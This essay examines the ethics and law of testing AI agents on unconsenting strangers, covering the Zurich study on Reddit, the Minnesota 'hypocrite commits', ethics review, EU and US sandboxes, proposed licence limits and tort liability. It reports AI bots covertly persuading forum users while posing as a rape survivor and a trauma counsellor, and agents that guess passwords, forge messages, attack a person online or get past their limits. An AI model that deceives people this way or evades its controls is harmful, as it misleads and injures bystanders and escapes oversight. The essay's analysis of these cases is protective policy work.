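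### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked a faculty ethics committee to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of its four studies would put AI-driven participants into online forums. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told reporters that such advice is not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

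The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI. The team's accounts posed as ordinary members between November 2024 and March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 34 accounts and analyses an archive of 1,532 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments.

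*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how software assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments. In the "generic" treatment, AI models received only the post. In the "personalised" treatment, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of that person's earlier posts and comments. In the "community" treatment, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had previously changed members' minds. The software generated 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

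Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and community-style comments 9%, compared with 3% for comments by people.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The comparison with human members is also flawed, because a program that can invent a suitable life story for every debate has an advantage over an honest person, even if it argues no better. Jaidka and Ahmed found that about 43% of the comments claimed an identity or experience that the software could not have had. One account described being a survivor of statutory rape, another said it worked at a domestic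 violence shelter, and a third argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man".

Profiling strangers to personalise comments was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it seems to have added very little persuasion. The difference between the personalised and generic comments was about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. In an instruction reproduced by 404 Media, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

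A member of the team read each of the agent's comments before it was posted, to check that it was not harmful, so a person approved the rape survivor's story. An ethics board that accepts human checking as a safeguard therefore needs to ask what the checker will refuse to approve.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and on 26 April informed their members in a post, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They said that they would have refused permission if asked. They also alleged that the ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. They wanted an apology, an internal review, a promise that future researchers would ask moderators first, and for the study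 not to be published.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were arguing with people. Such a loss of trust would also harm members who never received one of the comments, and the Common Rule would probably not count them as subjects.

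Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

An American board would have had more power to prevent this. Under the Common Rule, it could have made its advice a condition of approval, and the team would have needed the board's agreement before changing the design. Requiring the team to follow the platform's rules would have ended the study on this forum, since those rules banned what the researchers wanted to do.

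Even a stronger board would have had to predict the software's behaviour. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains what she would have checked: whether the risk was no greater than in everyday life, whether another method could answer the question, whether the knowledge justified doing without consent, and whether participants would be told afterwards and could withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist, but requiring the moderators' permission would have stopped the study anyway. Conditions like this are the most useful for experiments with agents, because they work even when the board's predictions are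 wrong.

The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that a bot widened the discussion even though it openly identified itself as AI. But that study addresses a different question, because nobody can measure covert persuasion on people who know about it. It would have been better to recruit volunteers who agreed that, at some point in the next four months, they might argue with an AI without being told. The volunteers would have been a little more suspicious than usual, which would have made the result less realistic, but they would have had a choice about taking part.

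### The "hypocrite commits"

The University of Minnesota's ethics board did not regard the people burdened by one experiment as research subjects. In August 2020, researchers at the university sent misleading patches, or proposed code changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits" because each appeared to fix a small fault while introducing a security flaw. They wanted to know whether the maintainers would notice the flaws.

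HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the researchers used false identities. According to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they submitted five patches in total under two invented names. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of the kernel.

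The researchers wrote in their paper that the university's board had found their study was not human research, and argued that they were studying the process for accepting patches, not individuals. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the kernel developer Ted Ts'o noted that the university still took this view in May 2021. He thought the university was wrong and suspected it of protecting itself, because the work had a federal grant and admitting that it involved human subjects could have got the board into trouble and forced the university to repay the money. Another commenter, one of four researchers who had complained to the conference that accepted the paper, argued that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm.

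The board's view is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the researchers wrote to particular maintainers and studied how they responded. But the words "about whom" give the board some support, and anyone who tests agents on strangers could use the same argument. The colleague, for example, could say that her findings are about the agent and that the shopkeepers' replies only show the conditions in which it worked.

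The experiment's five emails had much wider consequences. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, received more poor patches from the same university and took them for another experiment. He banned the entire university from contributing, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* recounts. The later patches were honest mistakes, but by then developers had to recheck nearly 400 of the university's earlier patches. A reader of LWN counted 85 people whom the final report thanked for helping. The researchers withdrew their paper. In *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), their department at the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

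Most of the harm came from lost trust. Once maintainers knew that someone at the university had lied to them, they could not tell which of the university's other patches were safe. A board that considered only the minutes needed to read five emails would have missed this. An agent could send such patches to a hundred projects in a day, and every project that found out would have the same doubt about its other contributors.

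### Attempts at repair

Computer scientists had noticed these problems well before 2020. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the principles of American research ethics to computers and networks. Those principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (doing as much good and as little harm as possible) and justice in who bears the burdens. The Menlo Report keeps all three and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to identify everyone with a stake in the work, which would include the café's owner and the kernel's maintainers. But the report is only guidance, and it had been available for eight years when the Minnesota researchers sent their patches.

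Medical researchers have faced a more dangerous version of the bystander problem. In 2017, an expert panel considered whether scientists could justify deliberately infecting healthy volunteers with Zika. The volunteers could consent for themselves, but not for a sexual partner or unborn child who might catch it from them. The panel concluded that the likely benefits did not yet justify such a trial. Shah, Kimmelman and other members wrote in *Science* in 2018 that existing oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders, and proposed a new kind of review for studies that pose them.

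Not every risk to a bystander needs consent. A researcher who drives to the laboratory slightly endangers pedestrians, and nobody expects her to ask them first. An experiment on how strangers react to an agent's emails is different, even if the emails are dull, because it needs the strangers to react, while the driver does not need the pedestrians. The six hundred people who heard from the artist's agent are therefore more like unwilling subjects than like pedestrians.

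The café's owner is closer to a pedestrian, since the colleague gains nothing from his loss, but that does not make the loss more acceptable. A rule that protected people only if the experimenter was using them would not cover victims of even the worst accidents, so a board should consider how badly the agent could hurt someone as well as why it came into contact with them. The board could then ask the experimenter to contain the agent, much as researchers keep an infected volunteer in a clinic, for example by letting it write only to people who have agreed to hear from it.

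NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors whether their paper describes the risks to "study participants" and whether an ethics board approved the work. *AgentForesight* (2026) and *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026), two papers on groups of AI agents, both answer that the question does not apply. This is plainly right for *Epistemic Social Learning*, because its experiments take place entirely in simulation. But researchers whose agent had emailed strangers might give the same answer if they considered the strangers part of the environment.

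The USENIX Security Symposium goes further and expects authors to consider everyone their research might affect. But its reviewers read the paper only after the agent has sent its emails, and they don't review experiments by artists, who have no paper to submit.

The Linux kernel developers wrote their own guidelines for researchers, which now require anyone who experiments on developers' behaviour to inform them fully and get their explicit agreement. After the Zurich affair, Jaidka and Ahmed called for audits of how AI systems make themselves credible. They warn that requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI is not enough, because it can also mislead people by how it presents itself as an authority. A statement in the AI Incident Database's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) condemns the secrecy of the Zurich study but defends public-interest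 experiments that researchers conduct openly.

Consultation suits a forum with moderators or a software project with maintainers. It helps the artist much less, because no one can speak for everybody her agent might contact in a city. Requiring her to disclose the AI would work in her case, and software could enforce this by adding a notice to every message the agent sends, with the name of a person to complain to.

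### Whether legal protection should depend on review

Under most safe harbours, a security researcher or a registered tester usually learns whether she was careful enough only after something has gone wrong. If prior review were required, a board could tell the artist before the first email that her agent has no reason to open login pages. The board could also keep the dated copy of her plan, which might otherwise be the gallery's job.

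Delay is the most common complaint about boards. The University of Minnesota's *Institutional Review Board* lists two panels for social and behavioural research that each meet at least once a month. These and eight biomedical panels together receive more than 10,000 applications, changes and reports a year. Columbia University's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that staff often complete their initial check within five business days, but studies that need the full board then wait for a meeting. This may be too slow for a tester who wants to examine a new model in the week of its release. However, she can begin with a closed test, and trying an agent on strangers is seldom urgent.

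Uneven expertise is a more serious problem. Board members who can judge a drug trial may not know how agents get round restrictions, or think to ask whether software enforces an agent's limits or the prompt merely states them. Most members also usually belong to the institution whose researchers they are judging.

Independent researchers may have no ethics board to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested ways for people to control an AI assistant. Its 113 participants gave informed consent and received $10 for about eleven minutes' work. The study had no ethics review because it had no institutional sponsor or access to a board. If legal protection depended on a university's approval, this careful researcher would not qualify, but the Zurich team might. New York's exemption for universities similarly leaves out independent researchers.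 Commercial boards will review independent projects, but their fees could easily exceed the budget of an artist with $100 a week.

Specialist boards open to any experimenter could meet much of this objection. Such a board might include an engineer who has run agents, a lawyer, and someone who could speak for likely bystanders, such as a shopkeeper or a forum moderator. The Common Rule already lets a single experienced reviewer approve certain low-risk studies, although only the full board can reject one, and it lets a university rely on a board that another organisation runs. A specialist board could publish standard limits for small experiments, approve plans that met them within a few days, and save its meetings for the rest. It would also need someone on call with the power to halt an agent the same evening.

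A review board that depends on fees from applicants has an incentive to please them. Public funding or a levy on AI developers would reduce that incentive. A board known for quick approvals would also attract the spammers whom review should keep out. Reducing that risk would require the board to publish its decisions and check at least some experiments while they are running.

Nobody appears to have compared reviewed and unreviewed agent experiments, so it is uncertain how much review would reduce harm. A committee had reviewed the Zurich team's study, but the team still deceived its subjects for four months. AI Digest's staff apparently adopted their approval rule without a board after the public complained, though a board might have suggested it earlier.

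If lawmakers do make review a condition, they should require operators to follow the board's advice as well as obtain its approval. The Zurich researchers had an approval number, but they broke the platform's rules against the committee's advice and, if the moderators are right, changed the design without asking the committee. An operator who behaves like this should lose any protection from prosecution. A finding like Minnesota's, that a project involves no human subjects, should not count as approval either, because the board may never have considered the risk to anyone. Even a thorough board cannot consent for the café's owner, so its approval should not affect his right to compensation.

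## Permission granted in advance by a regulator

An ethics board's approval does not change what the law forbids, but a regulator can waive a rule or a penalty for a particular trial if the legislature has given it that power. The artist would then know her legal position before her agent sent its first email, whereas with a statutory defence she would have to find out in court. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, amended in July 2026, contains unusually detailed rules of this kind for AI.

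### The European sandbox

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, every EU country must set up a regulatory sandbox for AI or join another country's. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it by a year. Providers and prospective providers can apply. A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

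A successful applicant agrees a plan with the authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, requires the plan to state an end date, the planned activities and the legal requirements being examined. Where the risks justify it, the plan must also include safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. The two sides can agree to change the plan during the trial, which would suit an agent that keeps doing new things. The authority has up to three months to decide on an application, and small firms normally pay nothing.

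Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants who keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act. They can also avoid fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance on it. For example, if the artist's gallery screen showed strangers' personal details, she could avoid a data protection fine only if the data protection authority had done both.

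Participants remain liable for any damage their experiment does to third parties. The authority can also suspend a trial, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These terms suit bystanders fairly well, but the protection does little for the artist because it covers only administrative fines, and a prosecutor could still charge her over the concert venue's calendar.

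### Testing outside the sandbox

Article 60 also allows testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The July amendment added AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It also allowed EU countries to set up similar schemes for vehicles and aircraft.

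Normally, a provider must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI before putting a system into service. A test that satisfies Article 60 does not count as putting it into service, so the provider can try it out first. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* gives the original conditions, most of which still apply. The main ones are:

1. The national market surveillance authority has approved the test and a written plan for it.
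2. The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
3. The subjects have given informed consent.
4. Suitably qualified people oversee the test.
5. People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This protects companies from slow officials, but it would be a poor rule for experiments with risky agents, because an overworked authority could approve a dangerous experiment without reading the plan.

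The rules on consent are stricter than those of an American ethics board, which can waive consent for low-risk research. *Article 61* requires the provider to tell subjects the test's purpose, its likely inconvenience, how long they will take part, how to ask for a decision to be reversed and whom to contact. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The only exception is for law enforcement tests that could not take place if the provider asked for consent. These tests must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

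The provider must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. Here too, the provider is liable for any damage.

Even these conditions don't cover some bystanders. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a subject is someone who "participates" in the test. A job applicant whom an agent interviews clearly participates. If the agent then tells her former employer that she is looking for a new job, the employer may not count as a participant, and she may lose her current one.

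The reversibility requirement also suits software that advises people better than software that acts. An employer can discard a ranking of job applicants and make a new one. The artist can delete a false event from the venue's calendar, but nobody can undo an email that six hundred people have read or a band's lost evening.

### Whether the artist's agent fits

The artist cannot use Article 60, because an agent meant to become well known in a city is not a high-risk system under the Act. She also could not get consent from people the agent had not yet chosen, or describe them in the plan, which must state the test's "population" scope. She does not need an exemption from the requirements for high-risk AI, because they do not apply to her agent. But the Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended purpose, and her agent may do more harm to strangers than a hiring tool that an employer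 checks carefully.

She might qualify for the sandbox. If she combines a rented model with her own software and runs the agent under her own name, she can argue that she is a prospective provider, because a provider can put a system into service for its own use. If she rents a finished agent, she is more likely to be a deployer, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. A deployer can apply only in partnership with a provider. A hobbyist who runs a finished agent for fun is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

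The artist would then have to compete for a place. Under the Commission's draft, authorities consider how much they would learn from a project, whether it serves the public interest, how innovative it is, and its "maturity and economic viability". She might do well on the first two, but poorly on economic viability, because her agent has $100 a week and nothing to sell. Viability is not a strict requirement, so a sympathetic official could still choose her. She would probably have to apply before the exhibition opened, because a system already in service is eligible only if its provider plans to modify it substantially.

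The July amendment allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to open a sandbox for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company like OpenAI could test its agents there under supervision, although small companies would have priority. A place in the sandbox would not have excused the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act offers no relief from hacking laws.

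### What American schemes waive

Utah's scheme is more flexible. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act allows the state's Office of AI Policy to negotiate an agreement with each applicant. An agreement can reduce civil fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate its users. All other laws still apply. As enacted, the scheme offered twelve months of testing with one possible extension. Applicants had to show that they had enough money to meet their obligations, which would be difficult for the artist. In *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, Banta (2026) reported in September that the office was still letting companies test under customised oversight while officials studied which rules the state needed.

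In one agreement, announced in January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The AI could renew only medicines on a set list that excluded controlled drugs, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Utah could license this because the AI made only one kind of decision and the patients had asked for it.

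The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets approved participants test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licences that state law would otherwise require. During the test, the state's attorney general and agencies may not pursue a participant for breaking a law they have waived. They cannot waive the Act's own bans, which include developing AI to encourage people to harm themselves. The protection does not mention private claimants or local district attorneys, who bring most criminal charges in Texas. If an agent had posters put up on a wall in Austin without permission, the wall's owner could presumably sue.

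The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal scheme under the White House's science office. Companies could apply to have federal agencies' regulations waived or modified for two years at a time, and for up to ten years in all. The CFAA is a statute, not an agency regulation, so a waiver would not obviously protect an operator whose agent broke into a computer. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) objects that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

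None of these schemes offers the artist much, because they were meant to help companies that have a product and are worried about a particular rule. She does not know which rule her agent will break.

### Who has benefited from sandboxes

Few people have yet used a European AI sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor in Dublin, in which Spain was the only one of 27 countries with a working sandbox. Five were building one, four had announced plans to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the main challenges. Providers may have little reason to join if they expect extra paperwork and only a small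 chance of a fine. Marcelin also warns that they may look for the least strict sandbox.

Regulators have more experience with sandboxes in finance, where Britain started the first one in 2016. Marcelin reports that studies credit financial sandboxes with reducing legal uncertainty and increasing venture investment. By the middle of 2026, two of the British regulator's innovation services had received more applications than in all of 2025, and 37% of the applications involved AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026). This evidence concerns benefits to companies and doesn't show whether supervised trials hurt fewer people than unsupervised ones.

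Critics who say sandboxes favour companies over public learning can point to Article 57. At the end of a trial the authority writes an exit report, but it can publish the report only if the participant agrees. The participant can use the report privately to speed up approval of its product. A company whose agent had deceived customers would have reason to refuse publication.

The criticism is only partly fair, because authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons learned. After its first trials, Spain's authority published guidelines that any company can use. The Commission's draft would also let authorities publish key non-confidential findings. But a general lesson such as "monitor outgoing messages" is less useful to another operator than the messages themselves. A regulator that licensed public experiments to gain knowledge should make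 publication a condition of the licence, with strangers' names removed.

EU governments still seem to have mainly companies in mind. On 4 December 2026 they agreed common principles for sandboxes in all sectors. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes these sandboxes as places where companies can try out products and services. Participants may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) welcomed the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Simplification may well help start-ups, but an artist usually wants permission for one unusual act, and the rule she would break may be sensible for everybody else.

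### The exemption for drug research

American drug law has a much stronger form of permission. Under section 872(e) of Title 21 of the US Code, the Attorney General can authorise researchers to possess, distribute and dispense controlled substances. The authorisation exempts them from state and federal prosecution for the activities it covers, so they don't have to rely on a prosecutor's leniency or prove a defence at trial.

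The Drug Enforcement Administration handles these exemptions and gives the researcher a letter that states the place and scope of the research and any limits on the exemption. Officials can write such a letter because they know what they are permitting. The law lists the substances by name, a chemist can identify a powder, and an inspector can weigh it. The powder also stays where it is stored unless somebody moves it. The exemption covers only three kinds of act, and the researcher chooses whether to perform each of them.

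Nobody else loses anything when a scientist keeps MDMA in a locked safe, so the state gives up only its own claim by exempting her from prosecution. If she stores the drug carelessly and a visitor takes some and falls ill, the exemption does not stop the visitor from suing her.

The Random Darknet Shopper would have been hard to license even under this law. The artists would have needed to persuade officials that an artwork was research, and to name ecstasy before they knew their bot would buy it. They could have asked for permission to possess anything the bot bought, but that would also have covered more dangerous drugs such as fentanyl.

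An agent that plans its own steps is even harder to license this way. The artist's agent might guess a password, forge a letter or libel a rival, each a different wrong against a different person. A list of permitted offences would always be incomplete, and permission for "anything the agent does" would let its operator ignore the whole criminal code. The regulator would do better to limit what the agent can reach.

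### What a licence for an agent would list

For the artist's exhibition, the terms might be:

1. **Tools.** The agent runs on a named version of a model. It can read public web pages, send email from one account and pay for things. It cannot open login pages, create accounts, hire people or publish posts.
2. **Spending.** It can spend $100 a week and $400 in total, and only with sellers on an approved list.
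3. **Contacts.** It can write to twenty strangers during the whole trial, and can write again only to those who reply. Every message says that an AI wrote it and gives the phone number of a person at the gallery.
4. **Duration.** It runs for four weeks, only while someone at the gallery is on duty.
5. **Stopping conditions.** Separate software freezes the agent if a stranger complains, if the agent tries to exceed a limit or if its log stops recording. A person must review what happened before restarting it.

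Under these terms, the agent could not have hired the courier, opened the false marketplace account or entered the calendar, and it would have written to twenty strangers instead of six hundred. The artist could still have learned how café owners respond to a machine.

A limit on quantity does not limit how much harm a single act can do. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh with one blog post, and the Shopper bought the pills with a small allowance. This is why the example bans posts and restricts the agent to approved sellers. One of the twenty emails could still contain a serious lie about someone, so a cautious regulator might also require a person to approve any message that names a third party.

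The limits must apply to the agent and everything it starts. The hacking system ARTEMIS, for example, ran up to eight helper agents at once. If each helper could write to twenty strangers, eight could write to 160, and the total would be higher if the agent kept replacing them. The licence should count messages and spending by the agent and its helpers together. It should also require a new decision from the regulator before the operator changes the model, since a new model may find ways round limits that constrained the old one.

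Before granting the licence, the regulator could have testers put the agent in a closed simulation and try to make it break each limit. Regulators would need engineers for this, and Ahern's concerns about capacity suggest that many countries would struggle to find them.

The hardest licence term to write covers what happens if the agent gets past a limit anyway. Losing all protection at that point would leave the artist without it when she most needs it, but keeping it whatever happened would give her less reason to maintain the controls. Article 57 protects participants who "observe" the plan, and it is unclear whether someone has observed a plan when her software has departed from it. A better rule would base protection on her own conduct. She would stay protected from prosecution if she had installed the required controls, left them on and stopped the agent when the licence specified,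 but not if she had switched off the log to save money or ignored a complaint because the gallery was full.

Even then, the licence should excuse only offences where only the state gives something up, such as possessing a prohibited item that a shopping agent bought by accident. It could also protect the licence holder from a fine for unsolicited email, as long as the agent stays within the limit on contacts. It should not authorise the agent to enter the venue's computer, because only the venue can give that permission.

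Such a narrow licence may produce a dull exhibition, and an agent with few tools will reveal less about how agents behave when they have many. The regulator can therefore widen the limits in stages. If the first twenty emails cause no complaints and contain no falsehoods, the artist could apply to send sixty more. If the agent has invented an endorsement from the mayor by the fifth email, the artist has learned something important about it, and the other fifteen emails are not sent.

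## Weighing what is learned against harm to others

Lawmakers should grant an exemption only if the extra knowledge gained by running the experiments in public is worth more than the expected harm to others. That harm includes any caused by operators who become less careful because of the exemption and by opportunists who claim it. Only the extra knowledge counts, because an operator could get the rest from a closed test or from volunteers.

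### An example with invented figures

Suppose an operator expects a public trial to bring her $20,000 in ticket sales and commissions, and to cost her $5,000 to run. On average, it will do $40,000 of harm to bystanders and teach the public something worth $15,000. For society as a whole, the sum is:

$20,000 + $15,000 − $5,000 − $40,000 = −$10,000

With full immunity, the operator can ignore the harm. She expects a profit of $15,000, so she runs the trial and society loses $10,000. If she has to compensate everyone she harms, she expects to lose $25,000 and calls it off.

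Now suppose the public would learn something worth $60,000. The trial is then worth $35,000 to society, but an operator who must pay compensation still expects to lose $25,000, because she cannot charge the public for what it learns. Immunity would get the trial done, but the owner of the wall and the people whose time the agent wasted would bear an expected $40,000 of harm so that everyone else could learn something. A public grant of slightly more than $25,000 would also get it done, and the operator would still compensate the bystanders. Alternatively, the state could subsidise the operator's insurance, for which an insurer would charge at least $40,000.

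The answer can change if the test can be run with consenting volunteers. Suppose such a trial had the same costs and earnings for the operator as the public version, harmed nobody and produced learning worth $45,000 to the public. Its net value to society would be $60,000. The public version would add only $15,000 of learning while causing $40,000 of harm.

An exemption also affects people other than the intended operator. Suppose no volunteers are available, and a trial with a net benefit of $35,000 goes ahead under immunity. The operator stops reading her agent's mail, which adds $15,000 of harm, and a spammer who claims the same exemption does $25,000 of net harm. Society ends up $5,000 worse off, although the experiment would have been worth running without these added harms. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and the number of impostors is especially hard to guess.

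### Punishment and compensation

Lawmakers can exempt an operator from punishment while still requiring her to pay damages. Suppose she receives a $30,000 grant for the more valuable trial and expects to come out $5,000 ahead after compensating everyone. If she also faces a one-in-ten chance of a conviction that she would pay $100,000 to avoid, she will still refuse to run it. A promise not to prosecute would remove this obstacle without reducing bystanders' compensation.

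However, punishment also deters operators who have no money to pay damages or whose victims are unlikely to sue. The state can give up punishment more safely if somebody has made sure that victims will be paid.

Lawmakers can also distinguish between claimants. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a limited shield that would protect a developer from claims by customers who chose to use its agent, but not from claims by third parties. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also separates people who voluntarily rely on an agent from outsiders. In an experiment, a café that agreed to deal with the agent could waive small claims in advance, while the owner of the wall, who had not agreed, would keep all his claims.

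The existing protections mostly do not affect outsiders' claims. The table applies these protections to the artist's project, and its last row shows the imagined licence with limits on tools, spending and contacts.

| Protection | Does she qualify? | Acts covered | Claims barred | Remedy for bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy | No, except perhaps for the false name | Good-faith security research | Federal hacking charges, but not enforceably | Can sue |
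| Portugal's Article 8-A | No | Proportionate search for flaws | Criminal punishment | Can sue |
| Planned UK defence | No | Scanning by accredited people | Prosecution for unauthorised access | Can sue |
| Owner's disclosure policy | No | Security tests within its scope | That owner's claims | Others can sue |
| AI developer's promises | Unlikely without an institution | Good-faith tests of the model | Developer's lawsuit, sometimes account closure | Can sue |
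| Art or public-interest defence | Perhaps | Slight intrusions, some possession | Sometimes prosecution or part of the penalty | Usually can sue |
| Ethics approval | Probably not needed | The approved plan | None | Can sue |
| EU sandbox | Perhaps, if she counts as a provider | The agreed plan | Some administrative fines | Operator stays liable |
| Utah and Texas schemes | Unlikely | Trials under the agreed terms | Some state penalties | Can probably sue |
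| Imagined agent licence | Yes, if she accepts the limits | Listed tools, purchases and contacts | Some prosecutions and fines | Can sue |

None of these reliably excuses the break-in at the venue, and none is likely to take away the wall owner's right to sue. But that right is of little use if the law doesn't recognise the loss or the operator cannot pay.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, an operator pays only if she was careless. Suppose the $40,000 in the first example is the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. A careful operator would then owe nothing and run the trial, and society would lose the same $10,000 as under immunity. A court could find it careless to run the trial at all, but courts usually examine how people did something rather than whether they should have done it.

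Strict liability would make her pay however careful she was. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, therefore considers it better than negligence at controlling how much people engage in dangerous activities. American courts impose it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage.

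The artist's project would probably meet neither condition. An agent that sends emails and pays couriers rarely injures anyone, and many people now run agents. Shavell thinks courts should drop the condition about common usage, because it leaves hunting, construction and other common dangers poorly controlled. Dropping it would not help the concert venue, which suffered no physical harm.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence. He objects that strict liability makes people pay all the costs of an activity even when others enjoy many of its benefits, which is the problem in the $60,000 example. Shavell would address this by combining strict liability with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could set the right subsidy for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can predict all its uses. The subsidy would be easier to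 set for a single experiment, since it has a budget and a stated question, and research funders routinely judge such proposals. Ramakrishnan also points out that a subsidised developer would still suppress any useful behaviour that might lead to a claim. An experimenter who pays for every offensive email may likewise make her agent so bland that nobody learns anything from it.

Ramakrishnan proposes changes to negligence law for developers, but two of them would help the artist's victims if courts applied them to operators. He would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, so the venue might recover the money it lost by turning away a band. He would also let a claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime, as the artist's agent did when it guessed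 a password.

The venue's own mistakes could still defeat its claim. According to Haykel, claimants in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia recover nothing if they are even 1% at fault for their own injury. If the venue used a weak password such as "concert", its whole claim might fail in those places. In most other states it would lose only part of its damages, unless it bore about half the blame or more.

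Missing evidence strengthens the case for strict liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes assigning liability by examining how a person and an AI system jointly planned an action, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of that planning. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, and a rule that requires proof of fault can reward such deletions. Ramakrishnan warns, though, that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. That would be a serious loss in an experiment, whose only public benefit is what people learn from it.

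### Operators who cannot pay

Much of the current debate concerns large companies. For example, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. An artist who has $100 a week, by contrast, may have no money to pay damages.

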